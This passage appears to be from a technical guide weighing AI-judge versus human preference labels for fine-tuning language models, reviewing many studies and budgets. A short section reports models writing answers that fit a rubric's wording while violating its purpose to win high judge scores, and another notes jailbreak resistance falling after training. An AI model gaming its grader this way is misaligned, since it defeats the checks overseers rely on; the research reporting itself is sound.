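In their 2023 experiments, Lee and colleagues varied only the source of the preference labels. They took existing pairs of answers, trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, and used each to train a policy from the same starting model. People then compared the two policies' outputs.

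| Measure | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, people preferred the judge-trained policy's summaries 50 per cent of the time and its helpful answers 52 per cent. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length cut their win rates against that model to 59 and 61 per cent, but the two policies stayed about equally good.

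The human datasets here were large, with 92,000 comparisons for summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. At that size, most of the random error in human labels should have averaged out, yet human labels still didn't outperform judge labels. A set of 300 human comparisons would presumably have done much worse on the same tasks. This is probably the strongest argument for using judge labels in a small team, though it relies on extrapolating from large datasets to small ones.

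Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on new human-labelled pairs than those trained on judge labels, scoring 79.3 against 74.2 per cent on summaries and 76.0 against 67.8 per cent on helpfulness. That advantage didn't carry over to the policies. This may be because part of it came from learning habits of the original annotators that the people who rated the final answers didn't share.

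Pooling the human and judge labels did not help in this experiment either. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for one trained on human labels alone, and this gap could be due to chance.

### Labellers trained on the task itself

A team that can get a few thousand human labels can train a small labeller on them instead of using a stronger judge. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of a set of 100,000 human-labelled pairs of chat answers, then had it label the rest. Policies trained on its labels scored about as well as policies trained on the human labels, and sometimes better. The small labeller also did better than GPT-4 working from a prompt.

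This is surprising, because the small labeller matched the human labels on only 60.6 per cent of pairs. Tao and Li blame noise in the human labels. Where the small labeller and the human labels disagreed, the reward model used to score the experiment rated the small labeller's choice higher 44 per cent of the time.

The test may also have been too insensitive to distinguish good labels from bad ones. Tao and Li trained one policy only on pairs where the small labeller had contradicted people, and it still achieved 69 per cent of the usual gain in score. As in the dollar-matched study, each policy was first trained to copy the chosen answers, so much of the gain probably came simply from seeing reasonable answers. GPT-4 also compared policies on 100 prompts and found them about equal, but no people rated the answers.

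The smallest human set in these experiments was a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,000 pairs, so the study gives no reason to think 300 pairs would be enough.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) seems to make a stronger case against untrained judges. In its tests on pairs like those in the training data, a judge given only a prompt trailed trained reward models by 9 to 36 per cent in relative terms. The judge's accuracy was about 68 per cent on UltraFeedback, compared with 74 for a trained reward model, and 69 compared with 94 on UltraInteract, a dataset of worked solutions in mathematics, code and logic.

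The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model the reward models were trained from, so the experiment provides little evidence about a much stronger judge. It doesn't show an advantage for human labels either, because UltraFeedback's labels came from AI. The reward models had learned each dataset's own standard, which the judge had no access to.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on UltraInteract didn't transfer well. On reasoning questions from RewardBench, it did worse than guessing, while the untrained judge scored 76.6 per cent. Mahan and colleagues got better results by training the judge to favour written reasoning that led to the dataset's verdicts. The trained judge scored 90.2 per cent on UltraInteract and 87.2 per cent on the RewardBench questions. But this was also large-scale training, since UltraFeedback alone has 61,000 pairs.

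### When people are the better choice

These results point to a few conditions that decide which labels to buy.

| Condition | Favours a judge | Favours people |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Widely shared, or easy to write down | Local and hard to put into words |
| Knowledge | Facts that the judge can check | Professional judgement on open cases |
| Language and culture | Widely used language, neutral topics | Smaller language, local values |
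| Cost of a repeated error | Low | High |
| Budget | Hundreds of dollars | Thousands, with the right people available |

A single entry in the right-hand column shouldn't decide the question on its own. There still have to be enough human labels to train the policy on what the judge gets wrong.

#### Shared and local taste

A judge works from written instructions, so it helps to know how much of a preference people can write down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 kinds of real choice, such as which stories Reddit users upvoted and which papers won prizes. One model predicted the choices from each text's scores on written criteria, and a second was trained on the texts as well as the scores.

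For upvoted stories, the first model ranked a preferred text above another 66.5 per cent of the time and the second did so 79.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50, so the criteria captured

(66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) = 57 per cent

of what was predictable. By field, written criteria captured at least 85 per cent in code, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61 to 85 per cent in fiction, humour and peer review. Individual tasks could fall outside those ranges. Crowd votes were generally harder to put into words than experts' selections.

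These figures don't directly measure what a judge would miss, because a judge asked for an overall verdict may notice things that no written criterion covers. They also give little reason to think that 300 labels would be enough to learn what the criteria left out. Spangher and colleagues needed data on the scale of the story task, which had about 96,000 texts, to do that.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares judges and people more directly. On questions with objective answers, language models matched the project's human-verified labels 75 per cent of the time, and people without AI tools did so 81 per cent of the time. On subjective questions, the figures were 63 and 76 per cent, so the gap widened from 6 to 13 percentage points.

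If a company's house style fits on one page, the team should write that page and give it to the judge. If colleagues keep rejecting answers because they "don't sound like us" but can't say why, their comparisons are more valuable. Three hundred comparisons may be enough if the difference turns out to be simple, such as a dislike of exclamation marks, but probably not if it depends on the situation.

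#### Expert knowledge

In medicine, judge models agree with experts fairly well when the task has clear rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement of 83 per cent across the 13 studies that reported it. Agreement was 89 per cent for checking facts in hospital records but 73 per cent for rating mental-health counselling. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) similarly reports agreement of 82–93 per cent on structured work such as extracting information, but 64–79 per cent on summaries and reports.

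These averages can hide failures on particular criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions from AI, cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It also cites a study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It recommends checking a judge on each criterion separately, because a judge may be able to tell whether an answer is complete but not whether it is safe.

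The direction of a judge model's errors matters for training. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), judge models and clinicians assessed whether answers to medical questions showed appropriate uncertainty. All four judge models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 50 answers, but a policy trained on such labels could learn to sound more certain than it should.

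Other specialist tasks show no such failure. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two judges agreed well with clinically trained raters on emotional support, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence from law is mixed. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert, but the test had only 30 documents. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), judges agreed with legal experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

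Disagreement among experts also limits what a policy can learn from a small dataset. In one of the healthcare studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority only 51 per cent. Matching any one of several experts is easy, so the lower figure is more informative. Because experts disagree, a policy trained on 300 labels from a single doctor may learn that doctor's habits along with sound medicine. The scoping review found that on complex reasoning, physicians agreed with each other hardly more than they agreed with the models.

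Expert labels are worth buying when experts agree with one another but the judge disagrees with them. If the experts disagree among themselves, the team should settle the labeling standard before buying labels.

#### Language and culture

The evidence that judges misread local values is suggestive but indirect, because most of it comes from simulated surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) tested four models, from 8 billion parameters to the frontier. On questions about values in different cultures, every model predicted individual answers much worse than simple statistical methods fitted to human data, and larger models didn't fix the problem. In the World Values Survey test, the model's average answer differed from the human average by a statistically significant amount in 94 per cent of comparisons.

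A judge may make smaller errors when choosing between two answers than when guessing a stranger's opinions. But a small human dataset has its best chance of beating the judge on cultural differences, which can be large and fairly simple, such as how formally a bank should address its customers. If the judge is 18 points off on that question, asking 8 local people would be as accurate. The classification results also suggest that it takes less human data to beat the judge in less common languages.

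#### Stakes

Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should set the standard in medicine, law and employment, because a judge's biases could pass into the policy and harm people. Average win rates don't capture how harmful errors are, so a policy can win most comparisons and still give dangerous advice in a few cases.

Three hundred pairs labelled by experts may include few examples of a rare but serious error. If a dangerous mistake occurs in 1 per cent of answers, only about six of the 600 answers in those pairs will contain one. For such errors, experts' time is probably better spent reviewing risky prompts than labelling a random sample of pairs.

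#### Budget

The budget condition follows from the crossover. In the example with 40 kinds of request and a 5-point bias, it takes 4,000 human labels to match the judge. Those cost $5,200 at $1.30 each, or $40,000 at $10 each, a plausible price for harder work. Human labels are most useful on expert tasks, but a small team is also least able to afford enough of them there.

Comparing the judge's choices with people's on the existing 300 pairs can show where human labels would help. If the judge and people choose the more formal answer at rates 10 percentage points apart, the human labels are very probably the better guide on formality, since their typical error is only 2.9 points. If the gap is 2 or 3 points, the team has no good reason to replace the judge on that trait.

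## Other ways to learn from a stronger model

A team can also use a stronger model to write answers, rather than judge them, and train the policy to imitate those answers. If they are much better than the policy's own, starting with imitation is probably a better use of the money than starting with preference labels. Labels become more useful once the policy's answers are about as good as the ones it could imitate.

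### Copying instead of judging

Researchers call this kind of copying supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. The stronger model acts as a teacher and answers each prompt once. Training then makes the policy more likely to write that answer:

loss = −log policy(teacher's answer)

Each of the teacher's answers is a demonstration for the policy to imitate. A 400-token demonstration provides a training target at each of its 400 tokens, while a preference label only records which of two whole answers is better. However, imitation uses no rejected answers, so the policy gets no examples of what to avoid.

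The two uses cost about the same. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 400 and the judging instructions have 200. Providers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and this example assumes five times as much. The last column gives the cost as a multiple of the price of reading one token.

| Task for the stronger model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
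| Write one answer | 100 | 400 | 2,100 |
| Judge two answers in one order | 1,100 | 1 | 1,105 |
| Judge them in both orders | 2,200 | 2 | 2,210 |
| The same, with 200 tokens of reasoning per verdict | 2,200 | 402 | 4,210 |

One quick verdict costs half as much as an answer, but two verdicts with some reasoning cost twice as much as an answer. Answers would also cost more if the teacher reasoned first. At these prices, the team should choose whichever method trains the better policy.

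People find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, but this may not be true of language models, which can often write a good answer more reliably than they can pick one out.

### When the judge is better than the teacher

Many open models from 2023 were first trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from GPT-4. The second stage brought large gains, which made AI feedback look very effective. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler explanation, that the gains came because GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5 and the policy had not been trained on any of GPT-4's answers.

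They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained several base models, including Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, in three ways:

1. Copy GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. Copy GPT-3.5's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts, then run DPO on the rest with GPT-4 as the judge.
3. Copy GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Adding GPT-4's labels usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over copying GPT-3.5 alone, though Llama 7B gained much less. But copying GPT-4 instead did at least as well on every base model. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave the same pattern.

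For a Mistral 7B model already trained to imitate GPT-3.5, DPO on GPT-4's labels added 14.4 points, while imitating GPT-4 added about 20. Reinforcement learning with a reward model added at most 3.4 points, and the researchers attribute this small gain partly to their limited computing budget.

When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Feedback therefore helped when the judge was clearly better than the model that wrote the demonstrations, and only if the base model could learn from it. Mistral 7B reached a 71.1 per cent win rate when the pairs included its own answers and 68.5 per cent when they included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B stayed at 45.0 to 47.6 per cent with either set. The base model mattered far more than whose answers the judge labelled, although every pair also contained an answer by GPT-3.5.

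Imitation can work better than preference training partly because a judge only chooses among the answers it sees. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the policy's on the 40th. Even with 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the policy's answers, preference training produces a worse model than imitation, because the pairs contain hardly any answers as good as the teacher's. If the policy sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could make it better than the teacher.

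The experiment probably overstates the benefit of imitation somewhat, because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and graded the results. The researchers expected GPT-4's grading to favor the policies trained on its labels. But Li and colleagues' later work on preference leakage found that training on a judge's answers inflated the scores it gave more than four times as much as training on its labels did. Some of imitation's lead may therefore come from GPT-4's bias toward text that resembles its own. No people rated the answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

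*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a model that writes and grades its own training tasks. Using a stronger model as the grader changed little. Running DPO on the stronger model's answers made the trained model worse, but training it to imitate the best of those answers made it slightly better. The training set was small, so these differences may not hold at a larger scale.

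Imitation also stops working at some point. *Olmo 3* reports that after the first stage of training, training the model to copy more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse. The same answers became useful again when each was paired with a worse one and the model was trained on the contrast between the two.

### Pairs that need no judge

Delta learning relies on that contrast and needs neither a judge nor a strong teacher. Two models of different sizes answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer always counts as chosen. Geng and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had built their preference data from much larger models' answers to about 271,000 prompts, and scoring those answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000.

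Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting policy but used answers from small models. The table gives the average score on 11 benchmarks after DPO.

| Preference data | Source of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | none | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | model size | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | model size | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | model size | 63.4 |
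| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original data | GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data, even though Qwen 3B scores only 57.5, about the same as the starting policy. The fifth row is the most useful for assessing GPT-4o as a judge, because only the labels differ from the row above. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of pairs, and training on its labels produced a policy of about the same quality. That policy's average was lower mainly because of a chat benchmark that penalises length, and GPT-4o's labels had made the answers longer.

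#### Why weak answers can teach

This happens for the same reason as in the experiment with bold headings, but here the effect is useful. DPO pushes the policy in the direction that separates the better answer from the worse one, and the policy can move further in that direction than either answer.

Geng and colleagues prove that this can work for a very simple classifier. They treat each model as an arrow and measure its skill by the cosine of its angle to the perfect classifier, so 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Let c be the skill of the model behind the chosen answers, r the skill of the one behind the rejected answers, and s the skill of the policy. Training starts by improving the policy if

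(c − r) × (1 − s²) > s × overlap

Here the overlap measures how far the difference between the two weak models' errors points in the same direction as the policy's own errors.

Suppose the weak models are 70 and 60 per cent accurate and the policy is 80 per cent accurate. Their skills are then 0.59, 0.31 and 0.81, and the left side is about 0.10. The overlap would have to exceed 0.12 to cancel it. Unrelated errors rarely overlap that much when the arrows have thousands of dimensions. In this example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of possible pairs of weak models would improve the policy.

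The proof assumes that the errors are unrelated, but real language models differ in consistent ways. Larger models also aren't better at everything. For example, Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than Qwen 1.5B. Training on pairs that favoured Qwen 3B lowered the policy's average score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's judged data also lowered it, to 79.1, so a general-purpose judge doesn't solve this problem either.

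The two models also have to differ enough in quality. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than it had been before training. During those runs, the policy became less likely to produce either model's answers. Since both models' answers were far better than the policy's own, DPO may have been teaching it to avoid good answers.

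#### The trouble with a single pair

Newer results are less encouraging. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a dataset of judge-ranked answers from many models and replaced the answers with ones from one larger and one smaller model. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the original data, but lost 0.1 points with the replacement answers, across five different pairs of models.

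Their explanation is that with a fixed pair, any habit that differs between the two models helps to identify the winner. If a habit appears in a share p of the larger model's answers and q of the smaller one's, a guess based on that habit alone is right this often:

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × |p − q|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, counting bullets identifies the chosen answer 70 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this rate. The policy can then reduce its loss by learning to use bullet points instead of learning to give better answers.

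Real model pairs showed strong patterns of this kind. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82 per cent of their pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in 55 per cent of the judged pairs. For mathematics answers from another pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly.

Mixing answers from more models should weaken these shortcuts, because a given habit then appears in both preferred and rejected answers. Curci and colleagues tested this with answers from nine models, ranked by the models' benchmark scores rather than by a judge. The table shows the average change in score on seven benchmarks.

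| Trained model | One pair of models (average of five) | Nine models, no judge | Many models, with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Variety helped three of the four models, but the judged data still gave much better results. That difference can't all be credited to the judge, because the judged dataset also had different answers. In a relabelling test that kept the answers fixed, Geng and colleagues found no advantage for GPT-4o's labels.

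It is unclear why the two studies disagree so sharply. The choice of pair may be part of the reason. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so the policy could not have learned that longer is better. But the OLMo pairs that Curci and colleagues tried also had no length shortcut, and they did poorly.

Olmo 3's developers used both methods and found that judged pairs and size-based pairs complemented each other. A small team has less reason to skip the judge, which can label 10,000 pairs for a small fraction of the $10,000 bill that skipping it would avoid. Delta learning is more useful as a cheap supplement, or as a baseline that the judge's labels should beat. A team that tries it should use several pairs of models and check how often the chosen answer is the longer one.

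### Splitting a budget between demonstrations and labels

Most teams will want some demonstrations and some preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) looked for the best split between the two in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were summarizing, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the share of demonstrations ranged from none to all.

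Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mix usually had more preference pairs than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations. In mathematics, though, the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

Leaving out demonstrations altogether hurt results, especially in mathematics. One test question asked for the price of a pair of boots, which was $104. The base model output "The boots cost $200" with no working. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it produced some steps but got stuck repeating the same line. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, it set out the steps properly and got the right answer. Across the whole mathematics test, using less than a tenth of the data budget for demonstrations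 before DPO improved results by 15 to 20 per cent.

The likely reason is that DPO holds the policy near its starting point, and the base model rarely wrote out its steps. A few demonstrations move the starting point to the right format, and preference training can then improve the content. Lowering beta helped a little, which fits this explanation.

These splits are measured in examples, but demonstrations and preference labels can differ in price. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics solution GPT-4o wrote as a demonstration and $0.0011 for each preference label it produced. At those prices, $100 buys about 43,000 demonstrations or 91,000 labels. The result for budgets under 1,000 examples matters mainly for human data, since almost any team can afford more than that from a model. When the researchers varied the price ratio, buying some demonstrations first and spending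 most of the rest on preferences was usually still worthwhile.

A policy that already follows instructions has already been trained on demonstrations, so it may need few or no more. A team starting from a base model could reasonably begin by training it on 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations from the stronger model, then have the judge label the policy's new answers.

### When labels are the better choice

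Labels are the better choice if the policy's answers are already about as good as the demonstrations the team can get. To check this, the team can have people compare the policy's answers with the stronger model's on 100 prompts, without knowing which is which. If the stronger model wins 85 of them, the policy can still learn a lot by copying it, but if it wins only 55, more copying may do harm, as it did for *Olmo 3*. It would be unwise to use the stronger model as the judge here, since it might favour its own answers.

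A team may also want to keep its policy's writing style. Imitation copies the teacher's style along with its knowledge, which is why Li and colleagues' classifier could usually identify a policy's teacher. If the policy generates both answers in a pair, the judge only chooses between answers the policy would produce anyway, although the judge's preferences can still change the style gradually.

Delta learning is another way to keep the policy's style, since the policy doesn't have to imitate another model. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to copy its own answers lowered the score to 62.7.

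Finally, a provider's terms or written permission may allow a team to train on the stronger model's verdicts but not on copies of its answers.

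## Combining a few human labels with the judge

Mixing 300 human labels into 20,000 judge labels barely improves the dataset. Suppose the judge mislabels a quarter of the pairs, or 5,000. If people relabel 300 random pairs, they fix about 75 of those mistakes, and the error rate falls from 25 to 24.6 per cent. Systematic bias also barely changes. If the judge picks the longer answer 70 per cent of the time and people pick it 55 per cent of the time, the mixed dataset still favours the longer answer 69.8 per cent of the time.

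The team could repeat the human labels to give them more weight. But making the 300 labels half of the data would take about 67 copies of each, and the model would probably memorise those pairs without learning anything general from them. Banerjee and colleagues also found that simply pooling sources mostly did worse than using the better one alone.

Human labels have more effect when the team collects them for pairs the judge probably got wrong, or uses them to change how the judge labels every pair.

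### Correcting the likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the judge's likely mistakes. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", and the method works like this:

1. A judge labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the users' criteria.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the team sorts them by margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.
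4. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the rejected answer, the team swaps the labels without asking anyone.
5. People label the pairs just above that point, where the reward model is less sure.
6. The team builds a new training set from the human labels, each repeated four times, and the judge's labels on high-margin pairs. It leaves out most of the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked.
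7. The team trains a new reward model on this set, sorts all the pairs again and repeats the cycle. The last reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

A reward model's margins can reveal mistakes in its training labels because the model learns the patterns that most of the labels share and gives a low margin to a label that breaks them. The method therefore mainly finds labels that are unusual for the judge. If the judge nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns to do the same and gives high margins to labels that wrongly favor the longer answer.

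As a safeguard, people check a sample of high-margin pairs amounting to less than 0.1 per cent of the data. If they often disagree with the judge, the team rewrites the judge's instructions. A team that suspects a repeated bias should probably check a larger sample.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, 161,000 pairs of answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used GPT-4o as the judge and ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset. On separate test pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent for HH-RLHF and from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent for TL;DR, with human labels on only 6 and 7 per cent of the full datasets, respectively.

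The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 4,000 prompts per dataset.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
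| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

These results support the paper's claim to match full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the effort, but the researchers collected no new human labels. When the method needed a human label, they took one from the existing dataset. They had first cleaned these labels by training a reward model on all the original ones and reversing every label it disagreed with, which was 25 per cent of HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of TL;DR.

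The simulated annotators were therefore far more consistent than real ones, and their choices followed patterns that a reward model can learn. The researchers cleaned the labels because human errors tend to fall among the same low-margin pairs as the judge's mistakes. A real team would have that problem too, and would spend part of its budget on pairs that people disagree about. The experiment is good evidence that targeted labels beat random ones, but much weaker evidence that 6 per cent would be enough with real annotators.

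Even these small percentages also require a lot of labelling. Six per cent of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 labels, or 485 hours at three minutes each, and 7 per cent of TL;DR is about 6,500. One round of corrections took about 1,600 labels for HH-RLHF and 930 for TL;DR. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the first round raised accuracy from 75.0 to 79.9 per cent on HH-RLHF and from 74.7 to 78.1 per cent on TL;DR. So around a thousand labels may produce a visible gain, but the study didn't test as few as 300.

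How the human labels are used in training matters as much as which pairs people check. Five rounds of targeted labels, about 8,000 in all, raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent with the repetition and the filtering, but only to 75.8 without them. Four copies of each label worked better overall than one or eight. Labelling in several rounds beat labelling everything at once by up to 4.2 points, though Xu and colleagues think two rounds are usually enough.

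A small team could run the cycle on a few thousand pairs so that 300 labels have more influence, but accuracy already seemed to drop when the researchers used an eighth of each dataset, which is still 12,000 to 20,000 pairs.

Another way to choose pairs is to pick those whose outcome is hardest to predict. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) rates the value of a comparison as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability a model gives answer A of winning. This value is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one answer has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

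In a simulation, ranking 100 items of known quality with this rule took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. But the simulation had no language model and compared the same items repeatedly, whereas a preference dataset usually has one comparison for each prompt. The rule also favors evenly matched pairs, which people label least reliably. It is probably more useful for ranking many answers to one prompt than for correcting a judge's labels.

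### Showing the judge similar human labels

A human label in the judge's prompt can affect thousands of verdicts. For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* retrieved human-labelled pairs with similar requests and criteria and showed them to the judges as worked examples.

They also used the human labels to decide what to judge next. For each human-labelled pair, they took p, the probability their current reward model gave to the human choice, and fetched k similar unlabelled pairs:

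k = 8 if p is 0.5 or less

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

Each pair that the reward model got wrong led to eight new pairs, while each pair it got right with a probability of 0.7 led to three. The judges therefore labelled mostly where the reward model was weakest.

In a test of one round, the developers filtered public preference data with different kinds of labels and measured the resulting reward model's average benchmark score. Plain judge labels raised the score by 0.1 points, and human labels raised it by 2.3. Retrieved examples added 0.9 points to the judge's gain, which closed a good part of the gap. The effect isn't large, though, since models trained on three comparable subsets of the data in a related experiment differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled the data.

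With only 300 human labels spread over many kinds of request, the closest match may not be very close. A team with a narrow task, such as answering questions about one product, is more likely to find a close one. Worked examples can make a judge worse, so the team should test their effect on pairs it doesn't use as examples.

The same project found that careful human labels helped much more than quick ones. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and notes on what the user wanted increased the gain to 1.1 points. When annotators could also use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves, the gain was 3.2 points. A team that can collect only a few hundred labels should probably let its annotators look things up, even if they finish fewer pairs.

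### Turning human labels into a rubric

A written rubric can apply to every request, including those with no similar example. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used a model to derive a rubric from 1,000 preference pairs. For each pair, the model listed 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differed and scored both answers on each. It then merged criteria that measured the same thing, and the researchers' procedure selected 20 of the merged criteria.

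The first version of the rubric favoured criteria that came up often. Frequency is a poor guide to what people prefer. Brevity, for example, may distinguish the answers in many pairs even if people choose the shorter one only half the time. The second version kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This change raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent on separate pairs, up to 3,000 from each of four datasets.

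That 3.6-point gain is the difference between two versions of the rubric. The comparison with no rubric is much less impressive. The table shows the results for judges that read the whole rubric before giving a single verdict.

| Judge | No rubric | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |

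The first version made every judge worse, and the second improved two of them by less than a point. When the judges scored each criterion before giving a verdict, the second version made no difference to Kimi and made Qwen 1.7 points worse.

Most of the gain between versions also came from UltraFeedback, the one dataset labelled by AI. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the second version beat the first by 9.3 points on UltraFeedback, but by only 1.0 to 1.8 points on the three human-labelled datasets.

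The effect is probably small because these datasets cover general chat. A strong judge can already predict fairly well what most people like in a chat answer, so a rubric describing those preferences adds little. A rubric should help more if users want something unusual, but the experiment didn't test this.

A set of 300 pairs can support only a simple rubric. If a criterion such as formality applies to a third of them, the team has 100 comparisons. That is enough to detect that people prefer the more formal answer 65 per cent of the time, but not 55 per cent. The team may do just as well by reading the pairs where the judge and people disagree and writing a few rules by hand.

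A policy can also exploit the wording of a precise rubric. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers that fitted a criterion's wording but violated its purpose. About 46 per cent of these attempts both received a high score and were confirmed as violations by a second model. Edits such as stating what not to reward reduced this to 36 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. Such exploitation matters most if the judge scores answers during reinforcement learning.

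### Reading the judge's internal signals

With an open-weight judge, a team can record the outputs of the model's earlier layers of calculation and use its human labels to train a probe, a very small classifier that predicts the human choice from those outputs. The earlier layers may contain information about people's preferences that the judge's verdict, which comes from the last layer, doesn't reflect.

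Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, showed each pair to the judge in both orders. At every layer, they applied the model's own output step as if that layer were the last, which gave a number v for how strongly it leaned towards answer A. They averaged v over the two orders and fitted one weight w for each layer. For a judge with 40 layers, the probe is

P(people prefer A) = sigmoid(b + w1 × v1 + w2 × v2 + ... + w40 × v40)

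It has only 41 numbers to learn, so a few hundred labels can be enough, and the judge itself doesn't change.

The table gives average accuracy over 50 judges on six of the eight benchmarks. The second column shows how well a classifier predicts the human choice from length alone.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
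| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

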